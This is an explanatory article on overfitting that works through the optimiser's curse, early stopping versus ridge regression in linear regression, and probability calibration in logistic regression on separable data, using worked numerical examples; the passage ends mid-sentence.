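# Why minimising training loss can harm learning: finite data, early stopping and regularisation

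## What the training loss measures and what it misses

In supervised machine learning, a model is trained on examples paired with the right answers, such as photographs labelled with the object they show, or passages of text paired with the word that came next. A loss function gives each of the model's outputs a number, usually zero for a perfect answer and larger for worse ones. Training adjusts the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it, a handful in a simple formula and billions in a large language model) to reduce the average loss over the examples.

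The answers to the training examples are already known, though, and people want to use the model on new photographs and passages. *Generalization in Deep Learning*, from the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, therefore calls fitting the training data "only an intermediate goal". For much of training, fitting the training data also improves the model's predictions on new data, because what is true of a thousand photographs of cats is mostly true of the next one. But any finite collection also contains accidental patterns and errors. The cats in it may be indoors more often than cats in general, or a few may have the wrong label. A model can lower its average training loss by fitting these accidents too, but that doesn't help it with new photographs and can make its predictions worse. A model is overfitting when its loss on new examples rises while its training loss still falls. The common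 remedies deliberately leave the training loss higher than it could be.

### Two averages

Rossi (2021), in *Empirical Risk Minimization*, defines the risk of a model g as

R(g) = E[ℓ(g(X), Y)]

where ℓ is the loss function and the expectation E runs over pairs of an input X and an answer Y from a fixed but unknown distribution. This is the test loss, or population risk: the average loss over everything the source could produce, weighted by how often it produces it. Since nobody knows the distribution, nobody can compute this number. The training loss, or empirical risk, puts an average over the n examples at hand in its place:

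R̂(g) = (1/n) · [ℓ(g(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(g(xₙ), yₙ)]

Test loss minus training loss is the generalisation gap.

How well the training loss estimates the test loss depends on how the model was chosen. Take the simplest loss, 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so that both averages are error rates and accuracy is one minus the loss. Suppose someone writes down a classifier before looking at any data, and it is right half the time. On 100 independent examples it will get 50 right on average, with a standard deviation of 5. It may get 44 or 57, but it is as likely to score too high as too low. The training loss of a model fixed in advance is an unbiased estimate of its test loss, which means that over many repetitions it averages out to exactly the test loss. The estimate also becomes more precise with more data. With 10,000 examples, the standard deviation of the accuracy falls from 5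 percentage points to half a point.

Training breaks the condition that the model be fixed in advance. McAllester (2020), in *Regularization*, defines the trained model as the one with the lowest average loss on the sample, and notes that its training loss is typically less than its test loss. Because the training loss was used to choose the model, it is no longer a fair estimate of how good the model is.

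### The optimiser's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in decision analysis, where a firm estimates the value of several projects and carries out the one with the highest estimate. The paper shows that the firm should expect the chosen project to be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. Each estimate is the project's true value plus an error. A project ranks highest partly because of its value and partly because of its error, so the error of the top project is positive on average.

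The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces their simplest case. Three options each have a true value of zero, and the estimates of those values have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who picks that option and trusts its estimate will overestimate its value by 0.85 on average. With thirty such options, the average overestimate is about 2.

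The same applies to classifiers. Suppose 1,000 classifiers are each right half the time, make their mistakes independently of one another, and are all scored on the same 100 examples. Each has an average score of 50%, but the best score among the thousand averages about 66%. That is a little over three standard deviations above the mean, which is where the largest of a thousand draws from a bell curve tends to fall. The best scorer's true accuracy is still 50%, so the 16-point gap comes entirely from choosing the highest score. With 10,000 examples instead of 100, the best score averages about 51.6%.

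For m coin-flipping classifiers and n examples, the expected lead of the best score over 50% is at most √(ln m / 2n). For a thousand classifiers and 100 examples, this bound is 18.6 points, somewhat above the actual 16. The gap shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so a hundred times more data makes it ten times smaller. Because the number of classifiers affects the gap only through its logarithm, going from ten classifiers to a thousand roughly doubles it, from about 8 points to 16.

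But a model with adjustable parameters amounts to a pool far larger than a thousand. McAllester's slides give the extreme case, in which a polynomial with enough terms can pass through any n data points, even if they are pure noise. The training loss is then zero whatever the data, so it carries no information about the test loss.

### A gap is not yet a decline

Choosing by training loss does no harm in the example of the thousand coin-flippers. The winner's score is badly inflated, but all of them have the same expected accuracy of 50%, so no other choice would have been better. The only effect is that whoever picked the winner expects too much of it.

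Smith and Winkler's simulations show that the size of the expected disappointment is a poor guide to how much value is lost by choosing the wrong option. They gave the three options true values spaced Δ apart and varied Δ. The disappointment figures here come from Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, which fixed an error in the published ones. When Δ is 0, the expected disappointment is at its highest, 0.85, but a wrong choice loses nothing because the options are equally good. When Δ is 1, the disappointment is 0.54 (the original paper had 0.22) and the chance of choosing the best option is 73%, so mistakes lose at least 0.27 on average. When Δ is 3, the disappointment is only 0.07, and the choice is right 98% of the time.

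Smith and Winkler's remedy supports this. They use Bayesian methods to pull each estimate towards what was typical before the evaluation, which removes the disappointment. But if all the options looked alike beforehand and all the estimates are equally noisy, the adjustment moves every score the same proportion of the way towards the same value. The order doesn't change, so the option with the highest score is still the best pick.

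This problem is related to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) list the optimiser's curse as one of four mechanisms behind the law and say it seems the easiest to beat.

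Demski and Garrabrant also describe a case where a Bayesian adjustment does change the choice. The true values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and each measurement is off by exactly 10, upwards or downwards with equal probability. Someone who picks the highest measurement considers only the half of the options with an upward error. Knowing how the errors work lets a person tell each error's direction from the measurement, correct for it, and choose from all the options. They caution that the calculation is often intractable in the cases of interest, and that it can be trusted only if its assumptions about the world are sound.

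For a real decline, the pool has to contain something worth losing. Put one classifier with a true accuracy of 60% among the coin-flippers, keep the 100 examples, and pick the top score, breaking ties at random. The results follow from the binomial distribution:

| Candidates, including the good one | Average score of the winner | Chance that the good one wins | Expected true accuracy of the winner |
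|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61% | 68% | 57% |
| 100 | 64% | 32% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 66% | 12% | 51% |

From the first row to the last, the winner's training loss falls from 39% to 34%, while its test loss rises from 43% to 49%. The good classifier still scores around 60, but at least one of the 999 coin-flippers nearly always gets a lucky 65 or 67. In *Multiple Comparisons in Induction Algorithms*, Jensen and Cohen (2000) traced both overfitting and what they call oversearching to this mechanism of selecting the highest-scoring item from many. They discuss several corrections, including the Bonferroni adjustment, which requires stronger evidence when more items are compared.

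Two conditions together produce the decline, and it disappears if either is missing. One is a shortage of data. With 10,000 examples, the good classifier scores within about a point of 60% and the best coin-flipper scores about 51.6%, so the good one wins almost every time and searching all thousand classifiers does no harm.

The narrow search's advantage also depended on the good candidate being among its ten. Ten candidates drawn at random from the thousand would include the good one only 1% of the time, and the winner's expected true accuracy would be 50.1%, worse than the 51% from searching the whole pool. Searching fewer candidates helps only if something other than the score, such as prior knowledge or a sensible order of search, has put the promising ones first.

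### How training searches, and four tools

Modern models have far too many possible parameter settings to score one by one, so gradient descent searches them in small steps. At each step, the program computes the gradient of the training loss at the current parameters θ, which measures how steeply the loss rises or falls as each parameter changes. To lower the loss, it then subtracts η times the gradient from θ, where η is a small number called the step size. Repeating this, often many thousands of times, produces a path of models, each with a slightly lower training loss than the last if the steps are small enough. Engineers choose the starting point, commonly with all parameters at or near zero, and the models early on the path lie close to it. These early models play the same role as the shortlist of ten. Whether they make a good shortlist depends on the problem, and for linear regression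 one can calculate exactly how the test loss changes along the path.

Early stopping means ending this process before the training loss reaches its minimum. It needs no change to the model or the loss, and it saves computing time. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) uses a standard scheme that splits a trained model's excess test loss into three parts. Approximation error arises because no model of the chosen kind is perfect, estimation error because the sample is finite, and optimisation error because training stopped short of the minimum, "often deliberately", as in early stopping. The paper is wrong to say that none of the three parts can be negative. Full training minimises the training loss, not the test loss, so a model that stops short can have a lower test loss. Its optimisation error is then negative, and this is exactly when early stopping is useful. In the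 pool above, the best classifier has a test loss of 40%, while the winner among all thousand averages 48.8% and the winner among the first ten 43.2%. The estimation error is therefore 8.8 points, and stopping after ten contributes an optimisation error of minus 5.6.

Regularisation is the wider family of changes to training that favour simpler or more typical models over a closer fit. In its most common form, the program minimises the training loss plus λ times a penalty Ω(θ), where λ sets how much the penalty counts. Weight decay, also called the ridge or L2 penalty, sets Ω to the sum of the squared parameters, which pulls them all towards zero. At λ = 0 only the data count, and their influence shrinks as λ grows until they hardly matter. Maier and colleagues observe that with unlimited data and computing power the penalty would be unnecessary. In the example of the thousand classifiers,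 a penalty would be like deducting ten points from each of the 990 that were not on the shortlist. The search would then pick the good classifier more than 60% of the time again while still covering all thousand, but only because the deduction falls on the right candidates.

A validation set consists of examples that the engineers keep out of training. Because the model's parameters did not depend on these examples, the average loss on them is an unbiased estimate of the test loss, as it was for the classifier written down in advance. On another 100 examples, the winner among the thousand will score about 51%, plus or minus five points, instead of 66%. Ma (2025), in *Goodfellow Deep Learning*, a set of notes on a standard textbook, describes the usual practice of tracking the validation error during training and stopping where it is lowest. The validation examples then can't be used to fit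 the model. Validation loss is also a proxy, and when it is used to choose between many models, the chosen model's validation loss tends to underestimate its test loss.

### Good enough

The idea of stopping at a good enough result is older than any of these tools. Herbert Simon, who worked in economics and psychology, named it satisficing in 1956. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes it as considering options until one meets or exceeds a threshold set beforehand, called the aspiration level. Simon was thinking of the chooser's limits. He wrote of people who satisfice "because they have not the wits to maximize", and chess was one of his examples, since nobody can evaluate all the positions needed to choose a perfect move. Machine learning already combines maximising with satisficing, as the encyclopedia notes. Engineers may maximise a classifier's accuracy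 and only require its running time and false alarm rate to stay within set limits.

Satisficing on a training loss would mean choosing a level in advance, training until the loss first reaches it, and keeping that model. The reason to stop there would be that further reductions no longer give good evidence of a lower test loss. Unlike Simon's reason for satisficing, this one applies even when there is plenty of computing power to continue.

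Suppose a satisficer accepts the first classifier in the pool to get at least 60 answers out of 100 right. A coin-flipper passes 2.8% of the time and the good classifier 54% of the time. If the thousand are tested in random order, about 28 coin-flippers would also pass, and the good classifier is the first to pass in only about 2% of cases. Taking the highest score instead finds it 12% of the time. If the shortlist of ten is tested first, the satisficer picks the good classifier 48% of the time, and the expected true accuracy is about 55%, compared with 51% when all thousand are searched in random order. So the threshold alone does not help here. Because a satisficer takes the first acceptable model, the outcome depends even more on the search order than it does for a maximiser. It also depends on the threshold level, and the training loss does not show where to set it.

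The training loss is seldom the error rate that people care about. A tiny change in a classifier's parameters usually changes none of its answers, so its error rate is flat almost everywhere and gradient descent has no slope to follow. Engineers therefore train on a smooth loss, most often cross-entropy, which depends on the probability that the model assigns to the right answer. McAllester distinguishes this loss from the "task loss", which is the error rate or other score that the engineers want to improve. The training loss is thus a proxy in two ways, because it is computed on a sample instead of the whole population and uses a smooth function instead of accuracy.

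## Linear regression: early stopping worked out exactly

Linear regression predicts a number, such as the price of a house, by multiplying each input by a coefficient and adding up the results. Its training loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the answer, averaged over the training examples. A short formula describes every step of gradient descent on this loss, so one can calculate when the test loss starts to rise and how much lower it is if training stops early.

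### The path of gradient descent

Inputs are usually correlated. For example, large houses tend to have many rooms, so if floor area and room count are put on the same scale, their sum varies much more from house to house than their difference. Statisticians therefore rotate the inputs into combinations that are uncorrelated in the sample, called principal components, or directions for short. Let s be the variance of the data along a direction. The larger s is, the more precisely the sample determines that direction's coefficient, because the inputs cover a wider range. When s is small, very different coefficients fit almost equally well.

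After the rotation each direction is a separate problem. As a function of the coefficient b along one direction, the training loss is a constant plus s(b − b̂)², where b̂ is the value that minimises it. Gradient descent moves b towards b̂ in steps proportional to the slope. As the steps get smaller, the path approaches a smooth curve in a time t, equal to the number of steps multiplied by the step size. If the program minimises half the squared error, which only removes a factor of 2, the curve obeys

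db/dt = s(b̂ − b)

and, starting from b = 0, the solution is

b(t) = (1 − e^(−st)) · b̂

Along a direction in which the data have variance s, the coefficient has covered a fraction 1 − e^(−st) of the distance to its final value by time t. It reaches 63% at t = 1/s, which is t = 1 when the variance is 1 and t = 100 when the variance is 0.01. If the data do not vary along a direction, the coefficient stays at zero. With steps of size η, the fraction after k steps is 1 − (1 − ηs)^k, which is close to the smooth formula when ηs is small. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) uses the limit of small steps, known as gradient flow, and bounds the difference between the two paths.

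### Bias and variance

Suppose that the true relation is linear, with a coefficient β along the direction, and that each answer also contains random noise with variance σ². With n examples, b̂ equals β plus an error whose variance is σ²/(ns). At time t, the fitted coefficient therefore differs from the true one by

b(t) − β = −e^(−st) · β + (1 − e^(−st)) · error

Squaring this, averaging over many samples and multiplying by s, the spread of the inputs, gives the direction's contribution to the test loss:

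sβ² · e^(−2st) + (σ²/n) · (1 − e^(−st))²

The sum over all directions is the excess test loss, the amount by which test loss exceeds the unavoidable σ². The formula assumes that new inputs vary along each direction as much as the sample did.

Its first term is the squared bias, which comes from the part of the true relation that the model has not yet fitted. It falls as t grows. The second term is the variance, which measures how much the predictions would change with another training sample. It rises from zero to σ²/n, and this limit is the same in every direction because weak directions have larger coefficient errors but smaller inputs multiplying them. Fitting a direction fully removes a squared bias of sβ², which for coefficients of similar size is smallest where s is small. So gradient descent tends to learn the useful directions first and the noise-dominated ones last.

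This example has two directions with variances 1 and 0.01 and true coefficients 1 and 0, and σ²/n is 0.1. Because the true coefficient in the weak direction is 0, any nonzero coefficient fitted there is noise. The training loss in the last column is an average over samples.

| Time t | Strong direction learned | Weak direction learned | Squared bias | Variance | Excess test loss | Training loss above its minimum |
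|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.200 |
| 1 | 63% | 1% | 0.135 | 0.040 | 0.175 | 0.247 |
| 2.4 | 91% | 2% | 0.008 | 0.083 | 0.091 | 0.104 |
| 10 | 100% | 10% | 0.000 | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.082 |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 0.000 | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.014 |
| 300 | 100% | 95% | 0.000 | 0.190 | 0.190 | 0.000 |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 0.000 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.000 |

The excess test loss is lowest near t = 2.4 and then more than doubles, while the training loss falls throughout. Up to about t = 10, the rise comes mostly from the strong direction, where the last 9% of the fit increases variance more than it reduces bias. After that, it comes from the weak direction, which slowly fits pure noise for several hundred units of time. The training loss falls by another 0.104 after t = 2.4, and about 0.095 of that comes from the weak direction.

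The damage grows with the number of such directions, since full training adds σ²/n to the excess test loss for each one. With a hundred weak directions instead of one, the excess test loss ends at 10.1, ten times that of an untrained model, while the best stopping time still gives about 0.096. More data reduces the damage. In the original example, a hundred times as much data would bring the final excess loss down to 0.002 and the best to 0.001.

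Moving the signal has a much larger effect. Let the true coefficients be 0 and 10, so that all the signal is in the weak direction and the excess test loss again starts at 1.0. At t = 2.4 it is 1.04, slightly worse than before training, because the model has fitted the noise in the strong direction and has hardly begun to fit the signal. The best stopping time is now about 240, and stopping there gives 0.191, compared with 0.200 from training to the end. Early stopping is worthwhile when the strong directions hold the signal, just as the shortlist of ten classifiers helped only because the good one was on it. Noise also doesn't always make the test loss turn upward. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, describe models for which training to the end is best even though many labels are random.

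### Ridge regression beside it

Ridge regression leaves the training time alone and adds the weight decay penalty to the training loss instead. Along one direction the program now minimises s(b − b̂)² + λb², and setting the slope to zero gives

b = s/(s + λ) · b̂

Like early stopping, this multiplies b̂ by a fraction between 0 and 1 that is smaller in weaker directions. In the two-direction example, the best penalty, λ ≈ 0.11, keeps 90% of the strong coefficient and 8% of the weak one. The excess test loss is then 0.092, compared with 0.091 for the best stopping time.

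The two fractions behave alike if λ = 1/t. Both are close to st when st is small and close to 1 when st is large. At st = 1, the stopped model has learned 63% of the coefficient and the ridge model 50%. Ali and colleagues turn this similarity into a bound. The part of the coefficient still missing under early stopping, e^(−st), is never more than the part missing under ridge, 1/(1 + st), so the bias is never larger. The part learned is at most 1.2985 times as large as under ridge, so the variance is at most the square of that, 1.69 times as large. The stopped model's excess test loss is therefore at most 1.69 times that of ridge with λ = 1/t, at every t.

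That bound holds for any true coefficients as long as new inputs resemble the sample. For new inputs with a different spread, Ali and colleagues prove it only on average over coefficients drawn at random with equal variance in every direction. Under the same assumption, they find that early stopping has between 1 and 1.22 times the error of ridge when both methods use their best settings. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 coefficients, this ratio was 1.0036.

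The match λ = 1/t is approximate, so the best setting for one method does not convert to the best setting for the other, and anyone who switches methods has to tune again. In the example, the best stopping time, t = 2.4, corresponds to λ = 0.42, where ridge gives 0.136. The best ridge penalty, λ = 0.11, corresponds to t = 9.1, where the stopped model gives 0.101.

Jolakoski (2026), in *Ridge Regression from Poisson Resetting*, explains where the match comes from, using an identity that the paper credits to Tibshirani. Suppose that someone stops gradient flow at a random time, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1/λ, and averages the resulting coefficients over all the times that might have come up. The average fraction learned is

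∫ λe^(−λt) · (1 − e^(−st)) dt = 1 − λ/(s + λ) = s/(s + λ)

which is exactly the ridge fraction. Ridge is thus a blend of early and late models from the same path, with 1/λ as the average stopping time. Jolakoski also pictures it as training that jumps back to the starting point at random moments, λ times per unit of time on average. If the starting point is not zero, the same calculation gives a ridge penalty that pulls the coefficients towards that point instead.

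### Rules for when to stop

Finding the best stopping time in the example, 2.4, relied on knowing the true coefficients. Applied mathematicians had been stopping this kind of iteration early since the 1970s, and neural network researchers since the late 1980s, mostly on the intuition that each step lowers bias and raises variance. *On Early Stopping in Gradient Descent Learning* (Yao, Rosasco and Caponnetto, 2007) derived a stopping rule for kernel regression by solving that trade-off. Kernel regression fits curves by running linear regression on a very large set of features computed from the input. An earlier draft by Yao and colleagues reported guarantees that were, in some cases, better than those for ridge-type methods.

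In *Early stopping and non-parametric regression*, Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2013) gave a stopping rule that can be computed from the training data without setting any examples aside. They first ran a simulation with 100 evenly spaced points on a V-shaped curve and noise with a standard deviation of 1. The error reached its minimum at or before roughly 20 steps and then rose. Their rule compares an estimate of the variance with an upper bound on the squared bias. The variance estimate is σ²/n times the number of directions learned so far, where each direction counts as st, up to a maximum of 1. The bias bound falls in proportion to 1/t. Training stops when the variance estimate exceeds the bias bound.

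For several families of curves, Raskutti and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rule by more than a constant factor in the worst case. In their simulations, the rule compared well with stopping by held-out data, especially in larger samples. But the constant factor can matter in small problems. In the two-direction example, the rule stops at t ≈ 0.58 with an excess test loss of 0.33, which is worse than training to the end. Using the rule also requires knowing the noise level σ.

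### Where the two methods differ

Early stopping uses the same stopping time for every direction, even when the best time differs between them. Suppose that both true coefficients in the example are random with variance 1, instead of being 1 and 0. The best fraction to keep in each direction is then s/(s + 0.1), which is what ridge with λ = 0.1 keeps. Early stopping reaches the best fraction for the strong direction at t = 2.4 and for the weak one at t = 9.5, so no single time is right for both. The difference is tiny here, with an average error of 0.1005 for early stopping and 0.1000 for ridge.

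Stark and Steinberger (2025), in *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent*, prove the general version. If the true coefficients are random with the same variance in every direction, gradient descent without a penalty never quite reaches the test loss of the best ridge model, except in trivial cases such as data with the same variance in every direction. They note that their results can fail when the true coefficients line up with the strongest direction of the data. This happens in the original two-direction example, where early stopping reaches a test loss of 0.091, compared with 0.092 for the best ridge model.

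This advantage can become large. With a hundred weak directions, the best ridge model has an excess test loss of about 0.118, compared with 0.096 for early stopping. To suppress the weak directions, ridge needs a penalty so heavy that it also shrinks the strong coefficient by nearly a fifth. Early stopping separates strong from weak directions more sharply because of the exponential in its formula.

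In *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) assume that the true relation is linear, that the signal is not too strong relative to the noise, and that the inputs meet certain technical conditions. They show that for every such problem and every ridge penalty, some stopping time gives an excess test loss within a constant factor of ridge's. This covers new inputs and unequal coefficients, the case that Ali and colleagues had left open, although the constant can be larger than 1.69. Ridge cannot always match early stopping to within a constant factor. For example, when the variance of the i-th direction falls as 1/i² and the signal is concentrated in the strongest directions, their formulas imply that the guaranteed error of stopped gradient descent can fall as n^(−8/9), while ridge's error falls no faster than n^(−4/5) even with the best penalty.

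The results that favour ridge assume equal variance in every direction. Wu and colleagues point out that this is a special case in which optimally tuned ridge is the best possible method. These papers therefore disagree about where the signal lies. Ridge does best when the signal is spread evenly over the directions, and early stopping when it is concentrated in the strong ones.

In practice, we can't try every possible t or λ, and this creates another difference between the methods. *Comparing Classes of Estimators* (2021) compares them when each is limited to a fixed, finite list of settings. Even when the signal is spread evenly across the directions, gradient descent does better if their variances fall off slowly, and ridge does better if they fall off quickly. The advantage of gradient descent can be arbitrarily large.

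Early stopping is not always the best method either. Wu and colleagues construct problems in which gradient descent on the full sample leaves an excess test loss of at least order n^(−0.2), whatever the stopping time. On the same problems, stochastic gradient descent with shrinking steps reaches order (log n)/n using each example only once. The gap exists even when the answers contain no noise, so fitting noise is not the cause.

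Other smooth convex losses, including common classification losses, have no equally simple formula for the path, but early stopping still loosely resembles ridge regression. Wu and colleagues cite a result that, when the early-stopping and ridge solutions are suitably matched, the ratio of their lengths is between 0.585 and 3.415 and the angle between them is at most 45 degrees.

### Is this satisficing?

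Early stopping looks like satisficing, because the program stops at a training loss above the minimum. A critic can argue that the program is fully optimising a better objective rather than satisficing, and for ridge regression this argument is exact.

Suppose that, before seeing any data, someone expects each true coefficient to come from a bell curve with mean zero and variance τ², and expects the noise to follow a bell curve with variance σ². By Bayes' rule, the probability of a set of coefficients given the data is then proportional to

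exp(−(sum of squared errors)/2σ² − (sum of squared coefficients)/2τ²)

Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −2σ²/n turns this into the average squared error plus σ²/(nτ²) times the sum of the squared coefficients. The most probable coefficients are therefore those of ridge regression with λ = σ²/(nτ²). Because this distribution is bell-shaped, its peak is also its mean, and predicting from the mean gives the lowest expected squared error on test data that any method can achieve under those beliefs. The higher training loss is a side effect of minimising this expected test error.

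A result about training on the penalised loss also supports the critic. Stark and Steinberger, still assuming evenly spread coefficients, ran gradient descent on the ridge objective and proved that with this λ or a larger one, and small enough steps, the test loss falls at every step. They call early stopping "superfluous" in this case. Without a penalty, the coefficient in a single direction starts at zero and passes the best value on its way to b̂, whereas the right penalty makes it converge to the best value.

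Sonthalia, Lok and Rebrova (2024), in *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression*, independently found the same threshold for training with a changing step size. When the penalty is below this threshold, stopping early helps on average whatever the variances of the directions, provided the steps do not shrink so fast that training stalls before it starts fitting the noise. They checked this on the pixels of 1,000 handwritten digits, with artificial answers generated from random coefficients. With no penalty or half the ideal one, the test loss generally fell and then rose. At one and a half times the ideal penalty, it fell throughout training. They suggest that a weaker penalty combined with early stopping may beat the ideal penalty. This can happen for particular coefficients, but Stark and Steinberger's results rule it out on average over evenly spread ones.

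The argument extends to early stopping without a penalty. Ali and colleagues show that the model at time t exactly minimises a training loss with a separate penalty of s/(e^(st) − 1) for each direction. It is also the exact Bayesian answer for someone who expects the coefficient in that direction to have variance (σ²/n)(e^(st) − 1)/s. In the two-direction example, stopping at t = 2.4 matches an expected variance of 1 for the strong coefficient and 0.24 for the weak one. Stopping early therefore amounts to assuming that the larger coefficients lie in the strong directions.

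But such an objective exists for every stopping time, including bad ones. Stopping at t = 0.1 is optimal for someone who expects the strong coefficient to have a variance of about 0.01, yet it leaves an excess test loss of 0.82. Since every stopped model optimises some objective, evidence that the model is good has to come from how well that objective matches the world.

Some stopping rules do satisfice. Sonthalia and colleagues describe the discrepancy principle, used in reconstructing signals from noisy measurements, which stops training once the training loss falls to about the noise level. In the two-direction example, the average training loss reaches σ² at t ≈ 1.2, where the excess test loss is 0.14, lower than after full training but well above the minimum. On a single sample, the rule is less reliable. With 100 examples, σ² is 10 in this example, and the lowest attainable training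 loss averages 9.8 but varies between samples with a standard deviation of about 1.4. If the noise is bell-shaped, the training loss never falls to 10 in about two samples out of five. The threshold is hard to use because learning everything there is to learn changes the training loss by less than chance variation between samples does.

### Getting the prior and the noise roughly right

The critic's better objective depends on two numbers that the training loss does not contain, the noise variance σ² and the prior variance τ², but they need not be exact. In the two-direction example, with τ² = 1 for the strong coefficient, the formula gives λ = 0.1 and an excess test loss of 0.092. The table shows the effect of misestimating σ²/τ².

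| Penalty λ | Error in σ²/τ² | Excess test loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No penalty | 0.200 |
| 0.01 | 10 times too small | 0.123 |
| 0.033 | 3 times too small | 0.100 |
| 0.1 | None | 0.092 |
| 0.3 | 3 times too large | 0.113 |
| 1 | 10 times too large | 0.275 |

Misestimating the noise by a factor of three in either direction keeps most of the penalty's benefit. Underestimating is safer, since even a tenfold underestimate works better than no penalty. Above about λ = 0.68, the penalty does more harm than fitting all the noise would.

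Stark and Steinberger estimate both numbers from the training data, using the average squared answer, the strength of the correlation between inputs and answers, and the variances of the directions. If the inputs predict nothing, the correlations will be about the size chance alone would produce, so larger correlations suggest signal. The method takes about as much computation as fitting one ridge model, while cross-validation, the usual alternative, repeats the work for every candidate λ. They prove that the estimates approach the true values as the number of examples and the number of coefficients grow together.

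The shape of the prior is harder to check than its size. The proof assumes that the coefficients are equally variable in all directions, strong or weak, and σ²/(nτ²) is the ideal penalty only if they are. In the earlier example, moving the signal to the weak direction raised the best stopping time from 2.4 to 240, although the noise and the initial test loss stayed the same.

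## Logistic regression on data that can be separated perfectly

Logistic regression predicts which of two labels an example has, such as spam or not spam, and gives a probability. As in linear regression, the model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. The sum is the score z, and the model assigns the label +1 a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A score of 0 means 50%, a score of 2 means 88% and a score of 10 means 99.995%. The other label is −1, and the loss on an example with label y is

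ln(1 + e^(−yz))

This is cross-entropy for two labels, or log loss for short. It equals minus the logarithm of the model's probability for the correct label. A score of 2 gives a loss of 0.13 if the label is +1 and 2.13 if it is −1.

### A loss without a minimum

The product yz is the example's margin, which is positive when the model classifies the example correctly. Data are linearly separable if some set of weights makes every margin positive. Scaling up those weights increases every margin and so lowers the loss on every example. As *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* (2021) explains, the training loss can get arbitrarily close to zero but never reaches it, so no finite weights minimise it.

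Separable data are common when a model has many inputs. If there are at least as many weights as examples, and the examples' input vectors are linearly independent, one can solve a system of linear equations for weights that make each example's score equal its label. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (Cao, Gu and Belkin, 2021) uses this argument. The argument works for any labels, including random ones.

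On perfectly separable data, gradient descent makes the weights grow without limit, but more and more slowly. Each example contributes to the gradient in proportion to the probability that the model assigns to the wrong answer, which is about e^(−margin) once the margin is large. If all margins equal b, b grows at a rate of roughly e^(−b), so at time t it is close to ln t. The margin is about 7 at t = 1,000 and about 14 at t = 1,000,000.

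Each example's pull on the weights falls exponentially with its margin, so the examples nearest the boundary between the two labels come to dominate the updates. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the direction of the weights converges to the maximum-margin one, which keeps the nearest training examples as far from the boundary as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training as mostly growth in the size of the weights, with a slow rotation towards this limit. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, show that with a fixed step size the gap between the margin and its maximum shrinks as 1/ln t, where t is the number of training steps, so halving the gap means squaring the training time.

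*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) uses this limit to explain why trained classifiers generalise, since standard bounds imply that classifiers with a large margin do well on new examples. Soudry and colleagues use the slow convergence to explain why continuing to train can help after every training example is classified correctly, even if the validation loss is rising.

### What happens to the probabilities

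The validation loss can rise while accuracy stays the same. Suppose 1,000 training examples have one informative feature, equal to +1 or −1, that matches the label 80% of the time in general and in exactly 800 of these examples. Each example also has a feature of its own, like a serial number, which is 1 for that example and 0 for all others. A new example has a new serial number, whose weight is still zero, so its prediction depends only on the informative feature's weight. The best value for that weight is ln 4, or about 1.39, which gives a probability of 80% to the label that matches the feature.

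The following figures come from solving the equations of gradient flow, again with t as the number of steps times the step size.

| Time t | Training loss | Training errors | Probability given to the likelier label | Test loss | Test errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.485 | 20% | 80.0% | 0.50 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 0.073 | 0% | 89.7% | 0.54 | 20% |
| 100,000 | 0.007 | 0% | 97.3% | 0.74 | 20% |
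| 1,000,000 | 0.0006 | 0% | 99.3% | 1.00 | 20% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.00006 | 0% | 99.8% | 1.27 | 20% |

At first, the 800 typical examples push the informative weight up and the 200 exceptions push it down, and the two effects balance when the model's confidence is 80%. Meanwhile, the serial-number weights grow slowly, and those of the exceptions grow four times as fast as the others because the model gives the exceptions' labels only a 20% chance. By about t = 2,400, the model has memorised every exception. The exceptions then affect the informative weight less and less, and it rises by about 1.4 with each tenfold increase in training time. Without the serial numbers, the data would not be separable, and the model's confidence would settle at 80%.

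The error rate never changes, because it depends only on whether each score is above or below zero. Calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, gets worse with each row of the table. It is easy to fix in this example, because dividing all the final weights by a suitable constant brings the predicted probability back to 80% without changing any classifications.

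### Labels that are partly random

Memorising the serial numbers does not reduce accuracy here, because new examples never reuse an old serial number. Usually, though, the features that a model uses to memorise its training examples also vary in new examples, so the weights on those features disturb its new predictions. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) analysed this situation in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, a separate paper from the comparison of ridge and gradient descent above.

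In this data model, the inputs follow a bell curve in many dimensions, with a different variance in each direction and a finite total variance. The label of an input x is +1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x·w*)), where w* is the true set of weights. The labels are therefore partly random, so even someone who knew w* would predict some of them wrongly. The results matter most when there are at least as many dimensions as examples, in which case the sample is separable even though the distribution it came from is not.

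They measure three things on new examples: the log loss, the error rate, and a calibration error, which is the average squared difference between the stated and true probabilities. In the serial-number example, the calibration error is 0.09 before training, when every stated probability is 50%. It falls to nearly zero by t = 100 and then climbs towards 0.04, the square of the gap between 100% and 80%. In the paper's data model, w* is best on all three measures, and they are linked by

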